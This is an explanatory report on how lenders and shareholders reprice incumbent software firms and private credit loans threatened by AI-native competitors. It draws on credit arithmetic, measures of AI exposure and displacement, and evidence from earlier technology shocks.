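# How lenders and investors reprice incumbent firms facing AI-native competitors

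## Who finances the incumbents, and what each investor is owed

Investors reprice a company when they change the price or terms on which they will buy or hold its shares and bonds or lend to it. Since 2025 they have repriced many established companies because they expect artificial intelligence to take some of those companies' customers. These incumbents have products and business models that predate generative AI, which writes text and computer code. Their challengers include AI-native competitors, which built their products and cost structures around AI models from the start, and the AI developers themselves. A turning point for lenders came in the first quarter of 2026. According to Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, the launch of Claude Cowork, a work tool from the AI developer Anthropic, made investors fear that companies would use AI to build their own software and cancel costly subscriptions.

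Most of the evidence on this repricing comes from software companies and the funds that lend to them. How the repricing affects a company depends on who holds its debt and equity, in what order they get paid, and whether they can sell their holdings.

### Shares, bonds and loans

A company raises long-term money by selling shares or by borrowing. Lenders have a fixed claim to interest and principal, and shareholders own whatever is left. If the company fails, senior secured lenders, who have a claim on its assets, collect first. Unsecured bondholders usually come next, and shareholders come last.

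Suppose a buyer acquires a software company for $1 billion, using $600 million of its own money and a $400 million senior loan. The $1 billion is the enterprise value, the value of the whole business to everyone who finances it. The loan-to-value ratio, debt divided by enterprise value, is 40%. If the business turns out to be worth only $500 million, the owner's stake shrinks from $600 million to $100 million, while the lender can still expect to be repaid in full. At $300 million, the shares are worthless and the lender gets back 75 cents on the dollar. If the business doubles in value, the lender gains nothing. Lenders therefore care mainly about how severe the bad outcomes are, and a share price can fall a long way on news that barely moves the price of a loan.

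| Claim | Place in the queue | Who can sell it | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a listed company | Last | Any holder, on any trading day | Market price |
| Shares in a company that a private equity fund owns | Last | The fund, if it finds a buyer or lists the company | The fund manager's estimate, until a sale |
| Corporate bonds | Ahead of shares, usually behind secured loans | Any holder, through dealers | Trades and dealers' quotes |
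| Syndicated leveraged loans | Usually first | Loan funds and other institutions, through dealers | Dealers' quotes, in cents per dollar of debt |
| Private credit loans | Usually first | The lender, but it rarely does | The fund manager's estimate, usually quarterly |

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt or a low credit rating. If the loan is syndicated, a bank arranges it and spreads it among many investors, who then trade it. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global Market Intelligence, notes that the market often treats a loan priced below 90 cents on the dollar as nearing risky territory, and one below 80 cents as closer to distress. A drop in price hurts the loan's holders but does not change the interest the borrower pays, because the contract fixes the lender's margin until the borrower has to refinance.

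In private credit, by contrast, a fund negotiates the loan directly with the borrower and normally keeps it. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) puts US private credit at about $1.4 trillion in the second half of 2025, a tenth of all US non-financial corporate debt. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, estimates in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) that the worldwide total was $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. That is about the size of either the institutional leveraged loan market or the market for high-yield bonds, which low-rated companies issue. Both figures are rough because authorities and data vendors have no common definition of private credit.

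Investors in these funds have traditionally committed their money for seven to ten years with no right to withdraw it. The Federal Reserve found that newer funds for individuals allow quarterly withdrawals, but that most plan to cap the total at about 5% of the fund's net assets.

Private loans rarely trade, so the manager values each one by projecting its cash flows and discounting them, often using the leveraged loan market as a benchmark. Many managers bring in outside valuation firms, but market participants told the FSB that different managers can still value comparable loans differently. The FSB also noted that managers may have an incentive to delay or spread out bad news. Dimauro (2026), in *The worry hanging over private credit*, reported that investors now accuse some of the biggest names on Wall Street of inflating their valuations. A steady valuation in private credit is therefore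 weaker evidence that a loan is sound than a steady market price would be.

Business development companies (BDCs) are US private credit funds that must disclose their holdings loan by loan every quarter, which makes them the most transparent part of this market. Much of what is known about private lending to software companies comes from these filings. About 170 BDCs held some $550 billion of assets at the end of 2025 and made a fifth of all US direct loans, according to the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026).

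### What a credit spread pays for

The credit spread is the yield on a company's debt minus the yield on a safe benchmark of the same maturity. Part of it covers the losses that lenders expect, and those losses depend on two quantities. The hazard rate of default is the chance per year that the borrower defaults, given that it has not done so yet. The recovery rate is the share of their claim that creditors get back afterwards. As a rough approximation:

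spread = yearly default hazard × (1 − recovery rate) + risk premium

If the hazard is 4% a year and the recovery rate is 60%, four of every hundred such borrowers default within the year, and lenders lose 40 cents on each dollar they lent to those four. The expected loss is 4% × 0.4, or 1.6% of the money lent. If the spread is 5 percentage points, the remaining 3.4 points are the risk premium, which compensates lenders for the chance that losses turn out worse than expected and for holding debt that is hard to sell.

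If AI doubles the hazard to 8% and cuts the recovery rate to 40%, the expected loss rises to 4.8%, three times the starting figure. The higher hazard alone would raise it to 3.2%, and the lower recovery rate alone would raise it to 2.4%. Both changes can happen together because a company whose customers abandon its product may default and leave its creditors little to sell.

The Federal Reserve makes a similar split for corporate bonds. Its "excess bond premium" is the part of spreads that a statistical model does not attribute to expected default losses, and it is used to gauge investors' appetite for risk. The split depends on an accurate estimate of those losses. A model fitted to past defaults could easily miss a real rise in expected losses from a threat with no track record, and the premium would then overstate investors' nervousness.

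By the same arithmetic, a company's borrowing rate differs from its cost of capital, the return investors expect to earn for financing it. With a safe rate of 4%, the loan in the example promises 9%, but its holders expect to earn 7.4% after losses. If expected losses rise to 4.8% and lenders want the same premium as before, the promised rate rises to 12.2% and the expected return stays at 7.4%. The borrower then pays more interest, although its cost of capital, in the strict sense, is unchanged.

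"Default" can also mean several things, including a missed payment, a bankruptcy, a restructuring that spares the borrower from either, or a breach of a covenant, which is a condition in the loan contract such as a ceiling on debt. In one series that the FSB cites, outright defaults in private credit run at about 1% a year, or about 5% with restructurings that in effect bail out the borrower. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports a finding by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that private credit defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and that breached covenants, rather than missed payments, drove the rise. A breach often costs the lender little, so multiplying a broad default rate by the loss rate from bankruptcies will overstate expected losses.

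### Why software companies borrowed so much

For most of the past decade, software was about as reliable a source of cash as lenders could find. Avalos and colleagues point to its recurring subscription revenue, high margins and low capital needs, and Vukelj adds that corporate customers found it costly to switch suppliers. Software companies own little that a traditional bank would accept as security, but private credit funds lent against their cash flows and intangible assets. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) describes how this lending helped to finance the shift to a digital economy after 2020. Low interest rates and bank regulation also helped. *The global drivers of private credit* (Avalos, Doerr and Pinter, 2025) compares countries and finds that private credit has a larger footprint where policy interest rates are lower and bank regulation is stricter.

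Private equity firms created the demand for loans. In a leveraged buyout, a private equity fund buys a company partly with borrowed money, and the company then has to service the debt. Buyouts of software companies peaked in 2021, when private equity firms bought more than 450 of them for $101 billion, by Struta's count. Debt covered as much as half of the price. Buyers paid rising valuations because sales at many software companies were growing by more than 20% a year. Vukelj reports estimates that software made up 27% of private credit's lending to private-equity-backed companies in both 2020 and 2022.

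Direct loans of this kind usually carry a variable interest rate and covenants tied to cash flow, according to the Banque de France (2026). Lenders usually measure cash flow by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). Many fast-growing software companies had little or no EBITDA because they spent their revenue on winning customers. Lenders devised the recurring-revenue loan for these companies, sized by annual subscription revenue. A company with $100 million of annual subscription revenue and no EBITDA could borrow nothing at, say, six times EBITDA, but $200 million at twice recurring revenue. The covenants typically switch to EBITDA after some years, by which time the company should be profitable.

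Such loans assume that the borrower will grow. MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026) finds that the software companies in private credit portfolios carry more debt than borrowers in other industries and depend more on future growth. Interest rates then rose, which made variable-rate debt more expensive, and software sales slowed. Struta attributes the initial fall in the companies' valuations to these two changes, with fear of AI adding to it later. A weak loan from 2021 is therefore poor evidence about AI unless one can separate the effect of AI from that of buying a company at a high price when interest rates were low.

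### How large the exposure is

The BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) gives the most quoted estimate of private credit lending to software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which rent software to customers over the internet. Private credit funds' outstanding loans to these companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of all direct loans. A third of private credit funds had lent to the sector.

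KBRA DLD's *SaaS borrowers account for just 8% of 2025 private credit loans* (2026) gives less than half that share. Loans to SaaS companies made up 8% of the $327 billion in private loans that DLD, a data service of the rating agency KBRA, recorded in 2025, and 9% of the $1 trillion in its historical database.

The two sources measure different things. The BIS (2026) includes every company that the data firm PitchBook places in its "SaaS" category, and its figures imply a total market of about $2.6 trillion, which must extend well beyond the United States. DLD looks at US loans, counts only SaaS companies owned by private equity firms, and puts other software companies in a separate group. How much each difference contributes is unclear, but the choice of category clearly matters. For *Private Credit*, KBRA's analysts sorted borrowers by their own reading of each business and included software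 of every kind. Software made up 22% of the debt they assessed, or $224 billion, which implies a pool of about $1 trillion, close to the size of DLD's database.

The best-supported estimate of software's share of US private credit is a fifth. Avalos and colleagues count about $115 billion of software loans in BDC filings, or 21% of BDCs' loans. Software makes up less of the traded US leveraged loan market, at 12% on an index that 9fin cites. Vukelj reports that software's share of new private credit to private-equity-backed companies fell to 22% in 2025 and to 15% in 2026 up to early October.

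Even one-fifth may understate the funds' software exposure, because funds choose their own industry labels. Bloomberg's *Private Credit's Software Bet Is Even Bigger Than It Appears* (2026) examined thousands of holdings at seven large BDCs and found at least 250 investments, worth more than $9 billion, that at least one of the BDCs had not labelled as software, although other lenders, the private equity owners or the companies themselves did. One lender classified Restaurant365, which sells software to restaurants, under "food products", according to Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt*.

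PYMNTS's *Private Credit Funds Understating Their Exposure to Software Struggles* reports how funds defend classifying a software company by the industry it sells to. They argue that the company depends on that industry's health, and that funds used such labels before anyone worried about AI. The labels are reasonable if the danger is a slump in restaurant spending, but they are the wrong way to sort loans if the danger is that AI can do what the software does, since that would hurt suppliers of restaurant and hospital software alike.

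### Two ways AI can harm a software company

Avalos and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can hurt incumbents. It can replace the product, so that a customer cancels the subscription because an AI tool does the same job for less. It can also make software cheaper to develop, so that more rivals enter the market. The incumbent may then keep its customers by adding AI to its own product, but it earns less from each of them. KBRA DLD describes a milder form of replacement, in which customers keep the software but pay for fewer user accounts because AI does part of their staff's work.

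A company with $100 million of revenue, $65 million of operating costs and a $25 million annual interest bill has EBITDA of $35 million, enough to pay the interest. If customers who provide a quarter of its revenue switch to AI tools, and the company can cut only $10 million of costs, EBITDA falls to $20 million. EBITDA falls by the same amount if every customer stays but the company has to spend $15 million more a year on AI features to keep them. In both cases, the company can no longer cover its interest from earnings.

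A lender whose covenants track recurring revenue would notice lost subscriptions sooner than higher costs. Lost subscriptions reduce recurring revenue at once, but higher costs leave it unchanged, so a company could lose most of its ability to pay interest without breaching the contract. Recurring-revenue loans fell from 51% of SaaS loans in 2023 to 27% in 2025, according to KBRA DLD. Lenders who rely on EBITDA covenants would see both lost subscriptions and higher costs once they affected reported earnings.

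## What displacement risk is, and how it is measured

Covenants reveal damage to a borrower only after it has happened, so investors who want to price the threat in advance have to work out which companies AI is likely to hurt. Many published scores of "AI exposure" are a poor guide. AI exposure is how much of the work of a company's staff or products AI can do, whether that helps or harms the company. Displacement risk is the risk that the company permanently loses revenue or margin to new entrants or a new technology, and either can be high when the other is low.

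### Three invented companies

A hypothetical securities depository, which keeps the official register of who owns which shares, has $200 million of revenue and spends $120 million on clerks and lawyers. AI could do two-thirds of their work. The law requires the depository's customers to use a licensed depository, and this is the only one. If AI saves it $30 million a year, its owners keep most of the savings.

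A homework-help company rents out textbooks and sells worked answers to their exercises. Most of its employees pack books in a warehouse, so its workforce has little exposure to AI. But its customers can get the answers from a chatbot for almost nothing.

The last company sells booking software to hotels. Travel slumps, some hotels close, and its revenue falls by a fifth. If travel recovers and the hotels return at the old price, this was an ordinary downturn. But twenty start-ups may have used AI to write similar software in the meantime, and the hotels may then return only at half the price, in which case part of the loss is permanent.

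| Company | AI can do the staff's work | AI can replace the product | Rivals can enter more easily | Demand is temporarily weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depository | Largely | No | No | No |
| Homework help | Little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hotel software | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

One year's accounts could look equally bad for the homework company and the hotel-software company. Comparing each with suppliers that have the same customers but sell something AI cannot replace helps show whether AI is the cause. If hotels are also buying fewer towels, the cause is probably weaker demand for travel. This check matters in 2026 because borrowers face other strains besides AI. Vukelj reported in March that the rating agency KBRA considered energy prices, inflation, interest rates and conflict in the Middle East a greater near-term threat to credit than AI.

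### How a workforce score is built

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) introduced the first company-level measure of how much of employees' work generative AI could do. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) extended the paper with more data and tests.

They began with O*NET, a US database that breaks 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave each task one of three scores:

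- 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality;
- 0.5 if that would require additional software built on such a model;
- 0 otherwise.

The model gave 14% of tasks a 1 and 22% a 0.5. Research assistants scored a sample by hand and mostly agreed with it. The researchers then averaged upwards:

occupation score = sum of its task scores ÷ number of its tasks

company score = sum over occupations of (share of staff in the occupation × occupation score)

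An occupation with 20 tasks, of which four score 1 and six score 0.5, gets 7 ÷ 20, or 35%. If half of a company's staff do that job and the other half do warehouse work that scores 5%, the company gets 20%. The staffing data came from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn, and covered 2,518 listed US companies. The average score was 35%. Among the largest companies, IBM and Intuit were near the top and Starbucks and Walmart near the bottom. Industry explained only 31% of the differences between companies' scores.

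The event was the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by score and followed their shares until December 14. The most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.45 percentage points a day, or almost 5% over the two weeks. The daily gap was 0.44 points after adjusting for overall market movements and 0.35 after adjusting for five standard risk factors. They found no significant gap just before or just after the window, and the gain did not reverse in the following months.

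So investors marked up companies whose employees did work that AI could do. Later evidence suggests they expected lower payrolls. Companies with exposure scores one standard deviation higher cut job postings more in exposed occupations, and analysts raised 2023 earnings forecasts for them by 2.6% more. Gross profitability rose slightly, but revenue did not change significantly. Exposure in a job's core tasks, such as error correction in proofreading, had a 75% larger effect on share prices than overall exposure.

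Owners keep such savings only if competition does not force them to pass them on to customers. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that markets are rarely that competitive, and they found larger gains at companies with valuable data of their own, which an entrant would struggle to copy. At a conference in May 2026, Schubert cautioned that exposure is not the same as adoption, or as the value a company gets from adopting (Atlanta Fed, *Research Spotlight 2*, 2026). At a given level of exposure, companies with more technically skilled staff were more likely to adopt AI.

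The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that their result reflected AI's effect on companies' products. The result held within industries and without the technology sector. It shrank only from 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure when they controlled for four indicators of AI in a company's products. But those indicators identify likely winners, such as chipmakers, cloud providers and companies with AI-skilled staff. None of them would flag the homework company, so the study leaves open how investors priced the risk of AI replacing a company's products.

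The 2023 version reports that finance and transport shares fell overall after the release, although the more exposed financial companies did better than the less exposed ones. In real estate and leasing, the more exposed companies did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues thought investors might have expected new entrants to displace them, but did not test that explanation, and two weeks of returns in one industry are weak evidence for it.

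A workforce score also doesn't capture changes in how investors view AI exposure. A software company with many programmers would score high in both 2022 and 2026. Investors favored companies with that kind of exposure when ChatGPT appeared, but later sold software companies when they began to fear that AI would displace their products.

Researchers can measure the net effect directly from share prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's shares moved with weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. They took the usage data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 400 models. When they converted the results into scores for occupations, existing AI-exposure scores explained less than 2% of the variation in the new scores. Occupations heavy in non-routine analysis, which rank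 high on task-based scores, tended to have lower market-based scores. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of world AI use and probably over-represents developers. The method also needs a share price, which most private credit borrowers do not have.

### Measuring displacement itself

The most direct evidence would be customers leaving or paying less. Suppose a software company starts the year with $100 million of subscriptions. Customers worth $10 million leave, and price rises bring in another $8 million from those who stay. Its gross retention is 90%, but its net retention, which includes the price rises, is 98%. Neither figure counts a prospective customer that built its own tool instead of subscribing. Multi-year contracts also delay when losses appear in either figure.

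Price per user can mislead in the same way. If a customer cuts its user accounts from 1,000 to 700 because AI does part of the work, and the vendor raises the monthly price per user from $50 to $60, the price rises by 20% but revenue from that customer falls by 16%. An investor needs both the price and the number of users, and private borrowers seldom publish either.

Without those figures, investors rely on product categories. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists businesses whose traditional offering overlaps with what AI now does, such as Grammarly (writing help), Chegg (study help), Rev (transcription) and translation agencies. The most important classification for lenders comes from Avalos and colleagues, who put about three quarters of BDCs' software lending, or roughly $86 billion of their $115 billion total, in horizontal and workflow tools. This category covers productivity, application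 and automation software used across many industries, and they consider AI substitution most direct there.

That figure is a loose upper bound on the loans at risk. A category describes what a product does, but whether a customer replaces it also depends on how deeply the product is built into the customer's work. A simple form-filling tool and a workflow system that runs a factory's approvals could both be counted. Categories can also miss borrowers that are at risk. According to Alternative Credit Investor's *KBRA* (2026), the agency's review of more than 2,400 mid-sized borrowers found AI risk spreading well beyond software and technology, so a fund with no software loans may still be exposed.

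Annual reports offer wider coverage but a weaker signal. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that 43% of US companies described AI as a material risk in their filings, while 23% described it as part of their main business. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. The study did not measure how much of this was boilerplate, which is a serious gap because lawyers have a strong incentive to list any risk that is getting attention. Classifying the text more finely only partly helps. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) puts displacement, competitive disadvantage, failure to adapt and eroding margins in a single category, so a bank worried about adopting AI more slowly than its rivals would be grouped with the homework company.

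*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same filings with other companies' patents. A language model summarizes the technologies that each company sells or uses and the patents that others have recently won. The method converts these summaries into strings of numbers, calculates how similar they are, and gives more weight to more valuable patents. A company scores high if others have patented valuable technologies close to its own business. Such a company can suffer because rivals' products improve or because rivals bid up the pay of the specialists it needs.

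Unlike most alternatives, this score has a track record. From 1997 to 2019, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a decline in profit growth of about 11% after one year and 29% after five. Revenue, market share and employment also fell. The score's weakness is that it leaves out unpatented innovation and innovation at unlisted companies, so it would not count a private AI start-up that keeps its methods secret as a rival.

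Rating agencies and lenders have access to private companies' internal information, and some now use their judgement to sort borrowers by AI risk. Vukelj reports that KBRA's analysts reviewed 495 software, data and telecommunications borrowers and rated 165 as relatively high AI risk. Those 165 already had the weakest finances of the group. Their revenue growth was among the lowest of any sector, and an unusually large share of them had falling sales.

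KBRA takes this as a sign that owners and lenders probably know about the danger and are managing it, but other explanations fit equally well. AI may already be taking customers, or the borrowers may be struggling under debts from 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI. Analysts may be quicker to see AI risk in a company that is doing badly. A fairer test would record today's ratings and check in two years whether the high-risk companies had lost more customers than equally weak companies rated low-risk.

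KBRA also used the screen to stress-test the 41 of the 165 companies that had debt due before the end of June 2027. If all 41 defaulted, the share of KBRA's borrowers in payment default, or at risk of it without help from owners or lenders, would rise from 3.4% to 4.8%. That is reassuring about the next year or so, but the test leaves out the other 124 companies, whose loans mature later, giving AI more time to catch up with their products.

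### Which software is hard to replace

Whether a customer leaves depends on more than whether AI can write the code. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the choice as a comparison of total costs. Leaving aside what is hard to price, such as convenience and trust, a customer gains by building its own tool if:

writing + checking + moving data + hosting and upkeep + expected cost of failure < subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

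A department that pays $30 a month for each of 50 people to use a screen recorder spends $54,000 over three years. Building a replacement for $10,000 and running it for $10,000 a year would cost $40,000, so the department would save money if the expected cost of failures stayed below $14,000. If the product were payroll software at the same price, and the replacement had a 5% chance of making a $1 million mistake, the expected cost of failure alone would be $50,000, and the department should keep its subscription.

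*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) sorts business software along similar lines. AI strengthens the case for building, rather than buying, both simple utilities, such as dashboards and basic workflow tools, and custom applications that set a company apart from its competitors. It changes little for standard software in regulated fields, such as healthcare records and financial reporting, where vendors have spent years on certification, and least for systems of record, the central databases that hold a company's accounts, orders or bank balances and connect to everything else.

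He thinks fears of an apocalypse are overstated for most categories of software. By a common rule of thumb, 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after the initial development. If development is 30% of the total and AI makes it free, a company that builds its own software still has to pay the other 70%, while a vendor can spread that cost over thousands of clients. Vendors can also use the same AI tools to improve their products. And a company that builds its own system is liable if the system doesn't comply with the law.

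Much of this defence consists of costs, which AI may also lower. The rule of thumb rests on work published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the maintenance. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and test software over many steps, can also repair it. Malo and colleagues measure programming tasks by the hours they take a person, and calculate that the length of task leading agents complete in half of attempts has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Agents can now operate a program through its screen, as a person would, so a vendor gains little by withholding its technical manuals.

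A vendor can also lose revenue without losing the customer. Klotz expects companies to keep a vendor's core system and build their own modules around it, which would take away the vendor's add-on sales. A customer that could plausibly build a replacement can demand a discount without building it. The lost revenue may be enough to get a highly indebted borrower into trouble.

In 12 days of public development in autumn 2026, contributors to the open-source Craft suite used AI agents to produce 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to compete with products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. By the project's own ratings, the typical application was 50% ready for real work, which suggests that AI has sped up writing code more than making it dependable.

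Networks protect some firms better than others. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had a huge community and years of answers. New questions fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026, although they had already dropped by more than a third between 2017 and 2022. Users came for answers, and a chatbot could supply those without the community. A payment network is safer because a customer needs the other party to the payment to be on it, and AI cannot replace that party.

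Legal responsibility and the need to share a system with outsiders look like the most durable of these defences. High switching costs and complicated code look weaker, since they protect a vendor only while switching systems and working with complicated code remain difficult for AI agents.

### What customers did in 2026

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed organizations in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Malo and colleagues report that 32% of respondents said their organization had passed up a software product or feature at least once because its own staff could build what they needed with coding agents. The share is large, but the question counts a $10 utility the same as a $10 million contract. It also covers purchases that never happened, which would not appear in any vendor's retention figures.

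Outright replacement seems less common. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors, while 77.3% said they were writing small scripts. US national accounts show no move away from vendors up to 2025. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while in-house software fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the accounts value in-house software by developers' pay, so they would not capture the extra output if a team built twice as much for the same wages. The data also end before the alarm of early 2026.

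Lenders told KBRA much the same in early 2026. Vukelj reports that borrowers' main performance indicators were broadly stable, but sales were taking longer to close and customers were moving budgets towards AI. Slower sales affect growth before they affect retention, and many of these loans depend on growth.

Customer losses are clearest in a neighbouring business, online marketplaces for freelance work. In the latest quarter that Malo and colleagues cover, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue was down 15.5%. Its managers partly blamed AI. Upwork lost 4.1% of its active clients, but its adjusted EBITDA rose by 12.3%. A lender who watched only Upwork's earnings would have concluded that its finances were improving.

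## What earlier technology shocks did to shareholders and creditors

Established companies have been losing customers to AI for only a few years, and many of the loans to those companies are not yet due. Earlier technology shocks have had time to take full effect, so they offer better evidence of how much shareholders and creditors lose, and in what order.

### Bond defaults after new companies arrive

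Becker and Ivashina (2022), in *Disruption and Credit Markets*, studied defaults on US corporate bonds from 1970 to 2019, using about 140,000 observations, each covering one issuer in one year. They excluded issuers that had gone public in the previous five years, so most of those left were established businesses.

They sorted companies into 30 industries and measured disruption in each industry over the preceding five years, in three ways:

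- how much venture capital funds, which finance young companies, had invested in it;
- how many times over those investments had earned back their cost;
- what share of its listed companies had made their initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public.

They then tested whether each measure predicted defaults in the following year, using a proportional hazard model. In simplified form:

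default hazard = baseline × e^(b × disruption + industry effect + year effect)

The industry effect accounts for some industries always having more defaults than others, and the year effect accounts for recessions. The coefficient *b* therefore shows whether, when unusually many new companies have been entering an industry, its incumbents default more than is normal for that industry and year.

They did default more as each of the three measures rose, but it is unclear by how much. The paper's introduction gives increases of 63%, 480% and 126% for a rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) in the three measures, from a base rate of 0.7% a year. The coefficients in the paper's tables imply far smaller increases. For recent IPOs, *b* is 2.269 and the standard deviation is 0.124, so a rise of one standard deviation increases the default hazard by about 32% (e^0.281 ≈ 1.32).

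| Measure of disruption | Rise in default risk, as stated in the introduction | Rise implied by the hazard model's coefficients | Rise in a simpler linear model, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested | 63% | 16% | 0.1 |
| Venture capital returns | 480% | 39% | 0.5 |
| Recent IPOs | 126% | 33% | 0.6 |

The smaller figures are more credible because anyone can recompute them, and the linear model's results are much closer to them. The default rate in the tables is also about 1% a year, not 0.7%. A 33% increase from that rate is three or four more defaults a year per thousand issuers.

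Becker and Ivashina found that defaults were high when venture capital investment in an industry was high, and concluded that entrants were succeeding at the incumbents' expense. Ordinary shocks, such as a rise in demand or cheaper fuel, help old and new companies alike, so if such shocks dominated, defaults would have been low at those times. Changes in market share support their conclusion. Companies whose credit ratings fell lost about 4% of their market share that year, and those that defaulted lost about a quarter. Companies that had listed within the past five years gained about 12%.

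Defaults also depended on who owned the technology. Industries in which individuals filed many patents later had more defaults, while those in which companies filed many had fewer. Becker and Ivashina use individuals' patents as a rough proxy for inventions made outside incumbent firms.

These findings don't show that venture capital causes defaults. A new technology or deregulation can both attract entrants and weaken incumbents. Entrants might also move in because they expect the incumbents to decline anyway. Becker and Ivashina consider this second explanation unlikely, because entrants would have had to predict the decline years ahead, and past defaults in an industry did not predict venture investment or IPOs.

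Easy money is harder to rule out as an explanation. Investors who are keen on an industry may fund its start-ups and lend too much to its older companies. Industries with many IPOs did contain more highly indebted companies, and the IPO coefficient fell by almost half when the researchers added controls for share valuations and technology spending. In 2021, money was flowing to both software start-ups and older software companies. Becker's early summary of the research, *Disruption and the Credit Markets*, attributed around 80% of the long-run rise in US bond defaults to disruption. That estimate deserves little weight because it treats a correlation as a cause.

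Very large companies and those with little debt seem to have escaped the higher default risk. The researchers found no clear difference in default risk between disrupted and quiet industries for companies worth more than about $5 billion, or for those whose debt was below 10% of their assets. The journal version of the paper (Becker and Ivashina, 2023) kept this exception. Size alone may offer little protection, though. Disruption was associated with a larger proportional rise in defaults among issuers with at least $500 million of bonds outstanding than among smaller issuers. The evidence is also weaker for companies at least seven years past their IPO or first bond, where only venture capital returns had a statistically clear link to defaults.

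Bond investors demanded higher yields on new bonds from disrupted industries than on bonds with similar ratings and maturities from other industries, which suggests that the rating agencies had not fully allowed for the risk of disruption. The size of this premium is again uncertain, because the paper's text gives 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for a one-standard-deviation rise in recent IPOs, while the coefficient in its table implies about 22. In a separate estimate, the premium was 33 basis points for high-yield bonds and not clearly different from zero for safer ones.

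Whether investors charged enough depends on whether the premium was 7 or 22 basis points. If creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, a 33% rise in a 1% default rate adds about 20 basis points a year to expected losses. A premium of 22 basis points would just cover that, while 7 would cover about a third of it. The comparison is rough because it compares the yield on a bond that may run for ten years with the risk of default in a single year.

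### Why share prices can fall before profits do

Creditors lose money when a company defaults, but shareholders can lose it as soon as investors expect profits to fall. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, used this to explain the long slump in US shares that began around 1970. They argued that investors foresaw the computer revolution and marked down the companies it would make obsolete, while the companies that would gain were not yet listed.

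Suppose a country's listed companies earn $100 million a year, and investors, who want a 10% return, expect those profits to last for ever. The stock market is worth $1 billion. Investors then learn that a new technology will halve those profits in ten years' time. The listed companies' value drops at once to $807 million, although they will go on earning $100 million a year for a decade. If the inventors' companies can expect to earn $100 million a year after that decade, they are already worth $386 million, so investors as a group are richer. But the inventors' companies are private, and the stock market's value excludes them until they list or a listed company buys them.

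*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of the US stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for ten years. By 1996 it had reached 132%, but companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. The rest came from companies that listed later, such as Microsoft in 1986.

The explanation depends on three conditions all being true, which Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) set out in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*: investors anticipated the revolution by early 1973, incumbents resisted the new technology, and the threat of takeover was too weak to make them change until the mid-1980s. In support, Jovanovic reports that shares fell most in the industries that relied most on information technology, and that households saved less, as people would if they expected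 to be richer later.

The main objection to explaining the fall in share prices by good news about technology alone is that the US economy was stagnating at the time. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, built a model in which such news was the only shock. The model could produce a fall in share prices as large as the real one, but it also produced a strong economic expansion. The published version of 2007 therefore considers the computer revolution together with a sudden slowdown in productivity growth.

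The other possible cause is the jump in oil prices in 1973. Jovanovic rejects this explanation because shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others, and because more expensive oil should have hurt current profits more than distant ones. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva, in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, suggest instead that expensive energy lowered share prices by making existing factories and machines obsolete. Their early draft from 2003, *Oil crisis, Energy Saving Technological Change, and the Stock Market Collapse*, estimated that this effect explained slightly more than a third of the fall in companies' market value relative to their capital.

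The 1970s are only weak evidence that investors can tell years ahead that a new technology will displace incumbents, because too much else went wrong in the same two years.

### Why share prices can rise and then fall

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer a different mechanism, which does not require incumbents to lose customers. In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology is. A few small companies try it out while everyone else watches, and the wider economy adopts it if the results are good enough. When the decision falls on a fixed date, the condition for adoption is:

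expected gain in productivity ≥ −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of existing capital that conversion would use up, γ is investors' aversion to risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is larger when more time remains for the gain to pay off. With the paper's standard settings, conversion uses up 10% of capital, and the expected gain has to be about 4 percentage points more output per unit of capital each year, on top of a normal 12%.

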